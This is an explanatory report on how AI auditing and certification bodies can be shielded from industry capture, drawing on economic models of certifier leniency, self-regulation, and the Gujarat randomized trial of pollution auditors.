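# Governance structures that keep AI auditing and certification bodies from capture by industry

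## Who checks whom, and what industry capture means

Buyers and governments often cannot tell whether a product is safe or a firm keeps its promises, so they rely on someone else to check. In an audit, someone other than the maker compares an organization or product with stated criteria. An audit may lead to certification, a formal statement, usually a certificate or label, that the product or organization meets a standard. Timber, aircraft, children's toys and company accounts are all audited or certified in some way. A few organizations now offer such checks for AI agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks with limited human direction.

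Auditing and certification bodies usually depend on the industry they check. Firms in the industry pay them, employ most of the people who understand the product, and control what outsiders can see. Capture means that a body's decisions shift steadily away from its public purpose and toward the interest of the industry it oversees. Dependence does not always lead to capture, and the practical problem is to find out which arrangements make capture less likely.

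### From the standard to the buyer

Suppose a developer sells online shops a customer-service agent that answers complaints and can issue refunds of up to $200 on its own. Shops that buy the agent want to know that customers cannot talk it into refunds they are not owed, and customers want to know that it will pay valid claims, but neither group can tell by looking at the agent.

A standard-setter writes the criteria, which require the agent to resist a set of scripted frauds, grant valid claims, and pass anything above $200 to a person. An auditor runs the tests and reports the results. A certifier uses those results to decide whether the agent meets the standard, and issues the certificate if it does. One firm often does both the auditing and the certifying, though ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the official international vocabulary for this work, has separate terms for gathering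 evidence, deciding on it and issuing the statement. An accreditor assesses whether the certifier is competent, impartial and consistent. Accreditors also have a body above them. According to *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated*, a page from the international bureau of weights and measures (BIPM), the body of that name became the single international authority on accreditation on January 1, 2026. The shop sees the certificate and buys the agent.

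The developer chooses and pays the certifier, which is called the client-pays model. The certifier pays its auditors out of that fee and also pays the accreditor. The standard-setter in this example gets its income from membership dues, mostly from developers. The shop pays the developer for the agent but doesn't pay any of the checkers, and the shop's customers neither pay nor choose them. So every organization that vouches for the agent gets its income, directly or indirectly, from firms that want agents to pass.

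Another arrangement is pooled funding, in which firms pay into a common fund and someone else picks and pays the auditor. Governments can also do part of the work. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing regimes, mostly American, and splits each audit into developing the test, collecting the evidence and judging it. In civil aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in all three. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and public bodies judge only the auditors. Stein and colleagues see a trade-off, since the most independent auditors may also be slower and less flexible than private ones.

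Company accounts have perhaps the most complete chain of checks. *Financial Assurance* (2024), from the US government agency NTIA, describes it as a possible model for AI. A private board writes the accounting standards, and private firms audit against them. A second board inspects those firms, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, approves that board's rules and budget. The refund agent's chain has no supervisor like the SEC, which can review or overrule the private bodies below it.

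Calling an audit "third-party" does not establish much about the auditor's independence. In the ISO/IEC vocabulary, a first party provides the product, a second party has a user's interest in it, and a third party is independent of the provider and has no user's interest. But Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, point out that some people would apply the label to a consultant the company hires, while others would say such an audit is not external oversight because the company pays for it.

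### Three bodies that govern an industry

Industry's influence also depends on who votes in the body that writes the rules. In a multistakeholder body, industry shares formal decision-making with groups such as civil society, users or governments. A self-regulatory organization (SRO) is a private body that writes and enforces rules for an industry, often under a government supervisor. Two existing multistakeholder bodies and one existing SRO have long records on funding, votes and conflicts of interest.

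The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) runs a certification system for responsibly managed forests and their products, but separate certification bodies do the audits. FSC has more than 1,200 members, who vote in environmental, social and economic chambers of equal weight.

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) coordinates the domain names and numerical addresses that computers use to find each other on the internet. ICANN too follows a multistakeholder model, in which businesses make policy by consensus with governments, civil society, technologists and individuals.

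The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a self-regulatory organization (SRO) that oversees American broker-dealers, the firms in the business of buying and selling securities. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises FINRA.

Of the three, only FSC runs a product certification system like the one for the refund agent. The other two are useful comparisons because they have had to make rules for an industry that provides most of their funding.

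### What counts as capture

The best-known account of capture concerns government regulators. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries, as a rule, acquire regulation and that it then works mainly for their benefit. The state can compel people, and an industry can use that power to obtain subsidies, barriers against new rivals, measures against substitute products, and fixed prices. Voters let this happen because each loses little from any one favor and would have to spend time learning about it. The industry gains a great deal, and it can offer a political party "votes and resources" in return.

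Stigler's main example is the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking short-haul freight from railroads. Texas and Louisiana capped the load at 7,000 pounds for a truck that served two or more railroad stations, and so competed with the railroad, but at 14,000 pounds for a truck that served only one. Across the states, limits were looser where the average rail haul was longer and railroads had less to fear from trucks. Stigler drew a lesson that applies directly to auditors: preaching to regulators is useless, and anyone who wants different decisions has to reward them for something other than serving the industry.

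Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in his article. The article's central claim was also too strong. A fifty-year reassessment at ProMarket puts overclaiming first among the article's five core weaknesses. A more serious problem is Stigler's method, which infers a rule's purpose from who gained. Almost any rule benefits somebody, so a search for winners will nearly always find some.

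Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a harder test. On their definition, capture consistently or repeatedly directs regulation away from the public interest and toward the industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Anyone who alleges it should therefore do three things:

1. State what the public interest required, in a form that evidence could prove wrong.
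2. Show that policy moved away from that benchmark and toward the industry's interest.
3. Show that the industry acted, on purpose and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move.

Few accusations of capture pass all three tests. One often-cited piece of evidence is an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law behind the new federal railroad commission, because the commission would come to see things the railroads' way. Carpenter and Moss answer that the letter records an interested observer's prediction and is not direct evidence that the commission went on to do so. They are almost as strict about the Civil Aeronautics Board, which by Stigler's count had not let in a single new trunk airline since 1938. They think it probably comes closest of any American case to passing all three tests,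 but they still find proof of industry action hard to establish.

They also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, the public is still better off with the regulation than without it, but under strong capture it would be better off scrapping or replacing it. In the refund agent example, a weakly captured certifier issues certificates that are less informative than they should be but still useful to the shop. If the certifier is strongly captured, its certificates leave the shop worse informed than if the shop had run a few tests of its own.

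Capture can also take the form of strict rules. Carpenter and Moss use the term "corrosive capture" for cases in which firms get rules or enforcement weakened, and contrast it with the older worry that incumbents use rules to keep rivals out. A captured standard-setter for AI agents might drop the requirement about valid refund claims because developers find it expensive, or it might demand paperwork that only the three largest developers can afford.

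The third test is hard to apply to certifiers. Suppose no developer asks for a favor, and the certifier goes easy only because it wants next year's fee. Its decisions favor the industry, which is capture in the plain sense given at the start, but whether the industry acted is less clear. A developer that shops around for the most forgiving certifier has surely acted, while one that renews a contract out of habit has done little. The plain sense is more useful for designing a certifier, since the shop is equally misled either way. The strict test matters when someone accuses a particular body of capture.

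### Neighboring failures

A certifier can pass a bad agent because its staff lack skill or never thought to run the right test. Raji and colleagues give the example of the US standards institute that tests facial recognition software. For years it did not measure differences between demographic groups. When it did, after outside researchers had raised the issue, it found that the software was up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men. Their account attributes the failure to limited capacity and does not mention industry pressure, so it describes incompetence rather than capture.

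Expert input is hard to tell apart from capture because the developer knows the agent best. *Regulatory Capture and Quality* models an industry that can influence a policymaker in two ways, one that only wins the policymaker over and one that also supplies useful information. In the model, the prospect of winning the policymaker over can lead the industry to supply more information, so making the policymaker completely immune to influence is not generally the best design. This is a reason to include developers in standard-setting, but not to let them outvote everyone else.

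Interests other than industry can also distort a body's decisions. A ministry might press a certifier to pass a national champion's products, and Carpenter and Moss accept that labor unions or activists can capture a regulator just as firms can. They count a change in the intellectual climate as industry capture only if it harms the public and firms deliberately brought it about for their own benefit. A certifier whose staff sincerely believe that light rules are best may be wrong without being captured.

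### Money, votes and personal ties

A conflict of interest is a tie, financial or personal, that gives a decision-maker a reason to favor one outcome. It raises the risk of capture, but many people with such a tie still decide honestly. Independence is the ability to reach and publish findings against a regulated firm's interest without suffering for it. The ISO/IEC vocabulary defines independence more narrowly, as freedom from another's control or authority. The refund agent's certifier would easily meet that definition because the developer neither owns it nor gives it orders, but it would still lose a client if it refused to certify the agent. Independence should include the ability to publish because a sound audit can do little good if the client controls how it is reported to the public. Raji and colleagues cite the conflicted reporting of a consultant's audit of HireVue, which sells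 hiring software.

Influence can reach a certifier or standard-setter through three channels. The most obvious is money. IAS's *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015 Section 4* (2016), an accreditation body's summary of the international standard for certifiers of management systems, states that "a client paying for certification is a threat to impartiality". ACCREDIA (2019), the Italian accreditor, singles out certifiers that have few clients or depend on one important client. A certifier of AI agents that served a handful of large developers would start out in that position.

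Votes decide who writes the criteria, who sits on the board and who can block a change. The IAS summary lists four threats to impartiality (self-interest, self-review, familiarity and intimidation). It omits voting power, presumably because the list concerns a certifier judging a client. An honest auditor would avoid all four threats but still protect nobody if developers had written the standard for themselves.

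Personal ties include past and future jobs, friendships, and the habit of seeing a problem as the industry sees it. An auditor's skills are often worth most to the firms under audit, so those firms are the natural next employer. Carpenter and Moss discuss a slower form, cultural capture, in which regulators absorb the industry's assumptions, perhaps without noticing.

### Why capture is hard to observe

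A lenient decision may be correct. If a certifier passes 95 of 100 AI refund agents, it may be too lenient, or developers with bad agents may not have bothered to apply. The pass rate alone doesn't show which. Likewise, a match between what a body decides and what its industry wanted isn't enough to show capture. *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (Carpenter, 2013) lists other explanations for such a match, including that the public's interest and the industry's sometimes coincide.

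A back-check, in which a second party repeats part of an audit to test its accuracy, gets further. If a second auditor, whom no developer pays, retests 20 of the passing agents and fails six, the certificates were too generous, but the result doesn't show why. Errors that mostly favor the client suggest its influence, but a hurried auditor also misses more faults than it invents. Better evidence of influence would be errors that are more common for large clients, or that shrink when someone else pays. If industry has weakened the standard itself, a back-check against that standard will find nothing wrong, so the benchmark has to come from outside it. Carpenter, writing at ProMarket, suggests the intent of the statute as one benchmark for a government agency. A private certifier has no statute, so the nearest substitute is probably the purpose in its founding charter.

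Each kind of evidence helps answer a different part of the question. Formal models can show that a way of paying auditors would reward lenient verdicts, under certain assumptions about what auditors want. Randomly assigning the payment scheme in an experiment is the clearest way to learn whether it changes what auditors report, but the finding holds only for the industry and place studied. Statistical studies cover far more audits, but the firms that choose a certain auditor may also differ in other ways. Case histories record what industry did, including letters, votes and threats to leave, but there are too few of them, with too many factors that are hard to separate, to show which feature of a body made the difference. The AI bodies' own rules and proposals show how they are designed, but most of those designs have not yet been tested by a large client who wants a different answer.

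## Models of why certifiers become lenient

In most formal models of lenient certification, a certifier weighs the risk of losing a client if it fails a bad product against the risk of getting caught if it passes one. The models differ mainly in who picks the certifier and in how well buyers understand its incentives.

### The basic incentive

Suppose the refund agent fails its fraud tests, and the certifier is deciding whether to pass it anyway. The developer pays a yearly fee, f. A failing verdict raises the chance that the developer leaves by p. If the developer would otherwise have stayed for good, its account is worth f / r today, where r is the discount rate, the yearly rate at which the certifier marks down future money. An honest verdict therefore costs the certifier p × f / r on average. Leniency has a cost too. With probability q someone exposes it, and the certifier then loses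 L through departing clients, legal claims or the end of its accreditation. Leniency pays when

p × f / r > q × L

Suppose a hypothetical certifier earns a recurring fee of $50,000 from a client, which makes the account worth $500,000 at a discount rate of 0.1. If the chance of losing the client by failing a bad agent (p) is 0.6, honesty has an expected cost of $300,000. If the chance of being caught passing the agent (q) is 0.05 and the resulting loss (L) is $4 million, leniency has an expected cost of $200,000, so the certifier comes out $100,000 ahead by passing it. With the other values unchanged, honesty would be more profitable if q rose above 0.075 or p fell below 0.4.

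Strictly, f should be the profit on the account. If the yearly audit costs $35,000 to carry out, the certifier stands to lose only $15,000 a year, and being honest costs it $90,000. But a certifier with little future profit also has less to lose from a scandal, so thin margins do not guarantee honesty.

If someone else assigns the auditor and the developer can't replace it, p falls to zero and so does the left side, however large the fee. Almost any risk of exposure then makes leniency against the auditor's interest. This holds only if the assignment also covers renewals and the auditor doesn't hope to sell the developer something else, such as consulting.

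Back-checks raise the expected cost of leniency. If they raise q, the chance of exposure, to 0.2, leniency costs $800,000 on average, well above the $300,000 it saves. To reach that level, a second auditor would have to recheck about one certificate in six, assuming it always spotted a wrongful pass. Exposure also has to cost the certifier enough to outweigh the savings. If the findings stayed confidential and cost the certifier only $500,000, the expected loss would drop to $100,000 and leniency would pay again. A field trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, covered in the next section, combined assignment with back-checks.

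### One large client or a hundred small ones

Two certifiers each earn $5 million a year. The first one's largest client is the developer above, which supplies 1% of its revenue. The second has a client that supplies 40%, or $2 million a year. With the same p and r, failing that client costs the second certifier 0.6 × $2 million / 0.1, or $12 million. Back-checks don't deter leniency here, because even certain exposure would cost only $4 million.

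Perhaps L should be larger for a scandal over such an important client. Take the extreme case, in which exposure closes the certifier and it loses all its revenue, R. If s is the client's share of that revenue, leniency pays when p × s × R / r is greater than q × R / r, which simplifies to

p × s > q

The left side is 0.006 for the 1% client and 0.24 for the 40% client. A 5% chance of exposure keeps the first certifier honest, but even a 20% chance is too low to do the same for the second. Larger fines would not change this, because a company can't lose more than it has. The remaining options are to limit any client's share, take away the client's power to leave, catch far more bad certificates, or make owners and staff personally liable.

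*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) reaches a similar conclusion about credit rating agencies, which bond issuers pay to grade the risk of their bonds. In its model, an agency is more likely to inflate ratings for an issuer that comes back often or has large bond issues. The paper cites an SEC finding that 12 firms arranged 80% of the deals in a sample of securities built from subprime mortgages.

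A certifier's financial accounts can understate its dependence on clients in two ways. First, if a trade association can persuade a hundred small clients to leave together, they act as one large payer. Second, an individual auditor may depend on a client much more than the firm does. Even at a firm where no client exceeds 1% of revenue, an auditor whose bonus depends on three clients still relies heavily on each of them.

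### Shopping for a verdict

A developer that can choose among several honest certifiers may not need a lenient one. Skreta and Veldkamp model an issuer shopping among agencies that each give an unbiased forecast of an asset's value. Issuers had been paying for ratings since the 1970s, but Skreta and Veldkamp argue that ratings became inflated only in the 2000s because assets had become more complex. Honest forecasts of a complex asset disagree more, so the highest forecast tends to be further above the true value.

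The same thing can happen with agents. Suppose an agent that deserves to fail has a 10% chance of passing any single audit by luck. If its developer pays for three independent audits and shows buyers only the best, the chance of a pass is 27%. If the agent behaves so erratically that its chance of passing each audit by luck is 30%, three audits raise the chance to 66%. No auditor has been lenient, so a back-check would reveal errors but no favoritism. The buyer would need to know how many audits the developer had bought.

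Bolton and colleagues allow the agencies to lie as well. In their model, half of all investments are good and never default, while the rest sometimes do. An agency receives a private, imperfect signal of an investment's type and proposes a rating to the issuer, which pays only if it decides to publish the rating. Some investors understand these incentives, and others trust every rating. The agency inflates a rating whenever its fee exceeds the expected loss from damage to its reputation, which is the inequality above for a single sale. Trusting investors make inflation more profitable because issuers will pay more for a good rating when investors believe it. The model therefore predicts more rating inflation in booms, when fewer investors check for themselves and fewer defaults expose bad ratings.

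Competition makes outcomes worse in much of this model. A second agency could give investors more information, but it also gives the issuer another chance at a good rating. If agencies tell the truth under either arrangement, a single agency produces more total benefit than two, though two truthful agencies still produce more than one that inflates. Camanho, Deb and Liu (2010), in *Credit Rating and Competition*, also find that agencies are more prone to inflate ratings when they compete than under a monopoly. The inequality suggests two reasons. A rival gives an unhappy client somewhere else to go, which raises p, and it takes a share of the future business that makes a good reputation worth protecting.

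These results rest partly on the assumption that investors can tell, after a default, whether the agency lied or made an honest mistake. Bolton and colleagues, who make this assumption, call it "somewhat extreme". Real investors would often be unable to tell, so real agencies probably have even less to fear from lying than the model implies.

In *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations*, Lerner and Tirole (2006) let a product's owner choose among certifiers that differ in how far they sympathize with the owner. A tougher certifier is less likely to endorse the product, but its endorsement persuades more users, so owners sometimes prefer one. Owners of attractive products need less help persuading users, so they pick friendlier certifiers and concede less to users. Some evidence from standard-setters supports this, though part of it comes from Lerner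 and Tirole themselves. Chiao, Lerner and Tirole, in *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, found that standard-setters friendlier to a technology's sponsors asked for fewer concessions and tended to attract better standards.

A lenient certifier may be a sign of a good product, but only if users know which certifiers are lenient. If a small shop can't tell a strict certificate from a lenient one, the developer takes on a harder review and gets no benefit from it. Lerner and Tirole's account seems to fit large professional buyers better, while a small shop is closer to the trusting investors in the credit-rating model.

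Bolton and colleagues propose that issuers pay before the agency reaches a verdict, and that agencies publish every rating an issuer has paid for. New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, got the three main agencies to agree to up-front payment in 2008. In the model, up-front payment removes the agency's reason to inflate ratings, and publication stops issuers from shopping for the best one. But an agency that is paid whatever it concludes has little reason to invest in research, so they also propose outside oversight of its methods. An up-front fee also doesn't remove the incentive to win next year's contract, where the refund agent's certifier had the most at stake.

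Certifiers are unlikely to disclose which products fail unless required to. *Fear of Rejection?* (Farhi, Lerner and Tirole, 2013) explains that sellers want to avoid the stigma of rejection, and that secrecy can also increase a certifier's market power.

### Self-regulation under a government threat

Members of a self-regulatory organization (SRO) can get lenient enforcement without shopping for it, because the SRO works for them. *Self-Regulation and Government Oversight* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2005) models an SRO that maximizes its members' welfare when it chooses how often to investigate them for fraud and how to punish them. It investigates less often than customers would choose. The threat of government enforcement makes it investigate more, but only enough to keep the government from enforcing the rules itself.

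Lax enforcement is profitable in this model because it raises brokers' fees. A client hires a broker to make an investment and can't see how well it did, so the broker could report a poor result and keep the difference. Clients can deter this cheaply if investigations are frequent and penalties follow. If investigations are rare, clients have to pay a large success fee to keep brokers honest. By investigating rarely, the SRO keeps up fees that competition among brokers would otherwise drive down.

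Van Koten and Ortmann (2014), in *Self-Regulatory Organizations Under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight*, turned the model into a laboratory game in Prague. One player chose for the SRO, and the other saw that choice and then chose for the government. In the model, the government cares about customers and pays more for each investigation than the SRO does. "Low" meant investigating 32% of the suspicious reports, and "high" meant 67%. The table shows the outcome of each SRO choice in the main version of the game.

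| SRO's choice | SRO's payoff if the government stays out | Government's best reply | SRO's payoff after that reply | Government's payoff after that reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | High | 8 | 6 |
| Low | 17 | Low | 10 | 9 |
| High | 11 | None | 11 | 13 |

Without government oversight, the self-regulatory organization (SRO) would choose low enforcement. If the government can respond with its own investigations, the SRO does best by choosing high enforcement, because that keeps the government out. The threat therefore roughly doubles enforcement without the government having to investigate anyone.

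The SRO's payoff from behaving well is only 11, against 10 otherwise, and players seem to have had trouble seeing the advantage. By the last rounds, 50–60% of pairs made the predicted choices, compared with 11% expected by chance. Van Koten and Ortmann say the results support the model. That is fair for players in the government's role, who nearly always made their best reply, but many in the SRO's role failed to reason one step ahead, as the model requires. A real SRO has lawyers who can do this reasoning, so the experiment may understate how well the threat works on organizations.

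The order of moves matters a great deal. In van Koten's *Self-regulation and Meta-regulation* (2018), the SRO can announce stricter checks than it carries out, so the government can't rely on the announcement, and the SRO leaves all enforcement to the government. The laboratory game has the same weakness. If the two sides choose at the same time, the result is no SRO enforcement and high government enforcement, with payoffs of 8 and 6, although both would prefer 11 and 13. Van Koten proposes a fairly light remedy, in which someone verifies that the SRO does what it has announced and penalizes it if not. A supervisor like FINRA's can do this as one of its jobs.

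The model also assumes that the government wants what customers want, so a legislature that the same industry has won over would pose no threat. *Reputations, Investigations and Self Regulation* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2007) shows that an SRO's investigations can crowd out the penalties that customers would otherwise impose through reputation, leaving the members better off and the customers worse off.

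### Paying AI auditors to be vigilant

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, find that paying auditors for every unsafe developer they catch fails. They model a market in which the government requires AI companies to submit to private regulators and pays those regulators itself. Each regulator chooses whether to invest in good detection tools. The companies see this choice and then decide whether to be safe.

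In the main example, investing costs a regulator 1 unit and gives it a 60% chance of catching an unsafe company. A regulator that doesn't invest catches nobody. The government's payment is 1.2 units. Suppose companies are careful only when they face a regulator that has invested. If the government pays for each catch, a regulator that invests ends up with −1, because the companies it faces are all careful and it has nobody to catch. A regulator that doesn't invest gets zero. Regulators therefore learn not to invest, and companies learn that they can be reckless.

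Bova and colleagues recommend paying the regulator every time and taking the money back if it missed unsafe behavior. This rewards effort only where effort changes what companies do. In that case, a regulator that invests keeps its payment and earns 0.2, while an idle one loses its payment and earns zero. If companies would be safe anyway, the idle regulator earns 1.2 and the one that invests earns 0.2. If companies would be reckless whatever the regulator did, investing loses money. In the simulations, some regulators still become complacent again.

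In the model, the government always discovers what a regulator missed, and Bova and colleagues accept that it would need its own capacity to monitor AI companies. If it found only half the misses, a regulator that had not invested would keep its payment half the time, and the payment would have to exceed 2 units instead of 1 to make investing worthwhile. The model also assigns each company a regulator, whereas the proposal behind it would let companies choose. That choice would make p relevant again, and companies could leave the regulators that had invested.

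### Who turns up to write the standard

The models so far treat the standard as fixed. The economist Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) helps explain who shapes it. Olson argued that people with a common interest often fail to act on it, because each can enjoy the result without helping to achieve it. Small groups whose members each have a lot at stake overcome this problem more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake.

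Suppose three developers would each save $1 million a year if the refund standard no longer required agents to grant valid claims. Two million customers would lose $3 each, a total of $6 million. Sending an expert to the standard-setter's meetings costs $200,000 a year. Any one of the developers would gain by sending an expert, even if it paid the full cost. No customer would spend $200,000 to save $3, although customers together would lose twice what the developers would gain. Stigler's voters stayed passive partly because becoming informed was too much trouble. Olson's point is stronger because it applies even to fully informed customers, who would each rather someone else attended.

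A standard-setter that opens its meetings to everyone can therefore expect most attendees to be developers. Reserving votes for other groups, as FSC does with its three chambers, limits what the developers can pass. But it doesn't give those groups time to read a 200-page draft, so the standard-setter may also have to pay experts to review it on customers' behalf. If that money comes from the developers and they can withdraw it, the experts have the same incentive to be lenient as the certifier does.

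Olson's argument applies to industry too. A thousand small developers would also be tempted to leave the lobbying to each other, unless an association gave its members something that outsiders couldn't have. A market with three large developers is harder to govern, because they are easy to organize and each supplies a large share of a certifier's income. The argument is weaker for people who act out of conviction, such as volunteers who attend standards meetings for no personal gain.

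### When reputation is enough

*Intermediaries Revisited* (Barnett 2011) examines the usual assumption that the profit motive makes certifiers accurate. The inequality implies that it can do so when no client is large and when bad products fail soon, visibly, and in a way that buyers trace to the certificate. The certifier must also expect many years of future profits. In a two-period version of Bolton and colleagues' model, an agency with a 20% chance of exposure tells the truth only if future profits are worth more than five times current profits, and one with a 5% chance only if they are worth more than 20 times current profits. An endless stream of equal yearly profits, discounted at 10%, is worth ten times one year's profits, which would be enough in the first case but not in the second.

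Reputation might therefore guard against paying fraudulent refund claims better than it guards against refusing valid ones. A shop that pays out on scripted frauds will see the losses in its accounts within months and ask who certified the agent. Customers whose valid claims the agent refuses are scattered, and many will never learn that it made a mistake. A certifier that relied only on its reputation would have reason to test strictly for fraud and be lenient about wrongly refused claims.

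All these models assume that the certifier is a firm that weighs fees against risks and knows the probabilities. But a new certifier of AI agents can only guess at p and q, and some auditors would refuse to sign a false certificate even if it were profitable. Others may become lenient without any such calculation, because they have come to see the product as its developer does. The models also leave out auditors' career incentives. An auditor who hopes to work for the developer in two years has a reason to be lenient that is separate from the certifier's finances, and that reason would remain even if someone other than the developer assigned the audit and paid for it.

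## Experiments on how auditors are chosen and paid

In 2009 the pollution regulator in Gujarat, a heavily industrial Indian state, let four economists change how some factories got their auditors. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) compares those factories with others that still chose and paid their own auditors. The economists assigned factories to the two groups at random, so the trial gives unusually direct evidence on the client-pays model.

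### The Gujarat trial

A 1996 court order required plants with high pollution potential to have a yearly audit. Each plant hired an audit firm, which visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants, and reported to both the plant and the regulator. As safeguards, audit teams needed technical qualifications and recertification every two years, no firm could audit a plant more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify auditors who filed false reports.

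Audit prices suggested that these safeguards weren't working. Plants that paid their own auditors reported an average fee of about $480, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the trial, cost around $800. Auditors and plants both said that a plant could buy a report for as little as $200. At that price, some auditors were probably not taking all the readings. The regulator distrusted the reports and gave them little more than a formal review.

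The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. For about half of them, the researchers picked the auditor at random and the plant had to accept the choice. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900. Engineering colleges, which didn't audit this class of plant and so weren't competitors, repeated a random 20% of the readings to check them, typically within two weeks. In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy, as measured by these checks. The least accurate quarter of auditors got about $700 per audit, the next quarter $800, and the most accurate half $1,050.

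In terms of the leniency inequality, the package removed the client's power to leave and raised the chance of exposure. The researchers had raised the money for the study, so the package wasn't quite pooled funding, and the trial could not show whether plants that finance a pool would try to influence whoever runs it.

Late in the second year, the colleges also made unannounced checks at plants under the old system. Auditors had reported 7% of these plants as over the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, while the colleges found 59% over it. The auditors' readings were just under the limit (75% to 100% of it) in 73% of cases, compared with 19% for the colleges' readings. If plants had been aiming for just under the limit, both sets of readings would have clustered there. Duflo and colleagues conclude that auditors made up the numbers.

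Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. In the back-checks, about 44% of readings were over the limit, so auditors were hiding roughly two of every three violations. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more violations where the plant hadn't hired them, so better auditors volunteering for the scheme can't explain the drop. Some false reporting continued under the new system, where 39% of auditors' particle readings still fell just under the limit, against 14% in the back-checks.

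### Did the plants pollute less?

About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by the economists' research network, J-PAL, reports a 28% fall in air and water pollutants combined. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, which fell by 0.30 standard deviations. The change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero.

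The average also depends heavily on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues argue that the extreme readings are genuine because those plants had a record of violations. Even so, the size of the effect on pollution is less certain than the effect on reporting.

Only the dirtiest plants seem to have cut their pollution, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose. The regulator's penalties probably explain why. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's power in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading was up to 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit. Accurate audits changed plants' behavior when the regulator was likely to act on the results. A certifier of AI agents cannot impose such penalties, so its honest verdicts will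 improve agents only if buyers or governments respond to them.

### What the package can't separate

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together because the sample was too small to test each one separately. They also doubt that some of them would work alone. A plant that could still choose its auditor would look for a lenient one even if a pool paid the fee. Back-checks would do little good if auditors could still win business by being known as lenient, and higher pay without checks would only raise auditors' income.

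The accuracy payments started a year after the other changes, so their effect can be partly separated from the rest. Once they began, reported pollution at plants in the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the comparison group. This suggests the payments made auditors more honest, but the researchers did not assign the payments at random. They had also just shown each auditor how its first-year readings scored against the back-checks, so some of the rise could be a response to those scores.

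The 80% figure comes from the end of the second year, when the accuracy payments were already in force, so it measures the combined effect of those payments, random assignment, fixed fees and back-checks. Auditors in the new system reported higher pollution from the start, before the accuracy payments began, so the other three features had some effect without them. A designer who copies only those three may not get the full 80%.

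An Indian policy blog, gulzar05 (2015), objects that the old system was "a very bad, even disingenuous, baseline", since independent auditors should be expected to be more accurate than auditors whom the factory picks and pays. The objection is fair about the size of the effect, because a certifier that already catches most faults has much less room to improve. But the old system was the law in Gujarat, and the developer of the refund agent picks and pays its certifier in the same way.

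### After the trial

The regulator kept part of the reform. According to 3ie, which funded the study, the regulator's leadership approved changes in 2012 and issued a revised scheme in January 2015. IGC's *Innovative regulations to reduce pollution* reports that the new guidelines ended fee negotiations between auditors and plants. Since March 2015, software has assigned auditors at random, and plants pay a fixed fee. An April 2020 notice, summarized in Simpliance's *Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) Issues Office Orders* (2020), still provided for random allotment in the following year. J-PAL describes the new system as an expansion of the tested reforms, but mentions only random assignment and fixed fees, not back-checks or accuracy payments.

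It is much less clear whether the audits stayed accurate. India's national auditor, the CAG, examined reports on 26 industrial units from 2017 to 2019. *Other important issues*, a chapter of the CAG's 2022 report, records that only six of the 26 reports calculated total air pollution emitted, and that five of those six got it wrong. Some air readings also disagreed with the regulator's own inspections. The regulator hadn't pursued the missing data, and the public couldn't see the reports. The review shows that an auditor can be independent of its client and still do poor work if nobody reads the reports carefully. It doesn't show that the earlier gains disappeared, because the units it covered included refineries and power stations, whereas the trial covered small and medium plants.

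Other Indian authorities have since adopted random assignment. In an order, the Odisha State Pollution Control Board (2017) chose auditors at random for a middle category of polluting industries, and exempted plants from routine inspection if they submitted an audit. With fewer inspections, the board has fewer chances to catch a false audit.

National rules followed in August 2025. The Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) requires random assignment and bars auditors with family or financial ties to the project. However, the rules also list audits "upon assignment by the project proponent" among an auditor's tasks, and leave fees to later guidelines. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) notes that the rules do not address conflicts arising from how auditors are paid. If a plant can still pick its auditor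 for some audits, an auditor has a reason to please it during the randomly assigned ones.

### Bias that auditors don't notice

A laboratory experiment can change one feature at a time. In *Does investor selection of auditors enhance auditor independence?*, Mayhew and Pike (2004) varied who could hire and fire the auditor. Violations of independence, which they measured directly, were less common when investors, rather than managers, had this power. The equivalent for the refund agent would be to let shops choose the certifier. Small shops might each leave the choice to others, as Olson would predict, so someone would probably have to choose for them.

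The Gujarat auditors presumably knew that their numbers were false, but other auditors may be biased without knowing it. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) calls this process moral seduction and uses it to explain why professionals often fail to see how much a conflict of interest has compromised them.

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested whether conflicts of interest biased the judgment of 139 auditors from one of the Big Four accounting firms. Each auditor read five cases in which accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half were told that the company had hired them as its auditor, and half that they were working for an outside investor. Those working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, against 21% for those working for the investor. Years of experience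 made no difference.

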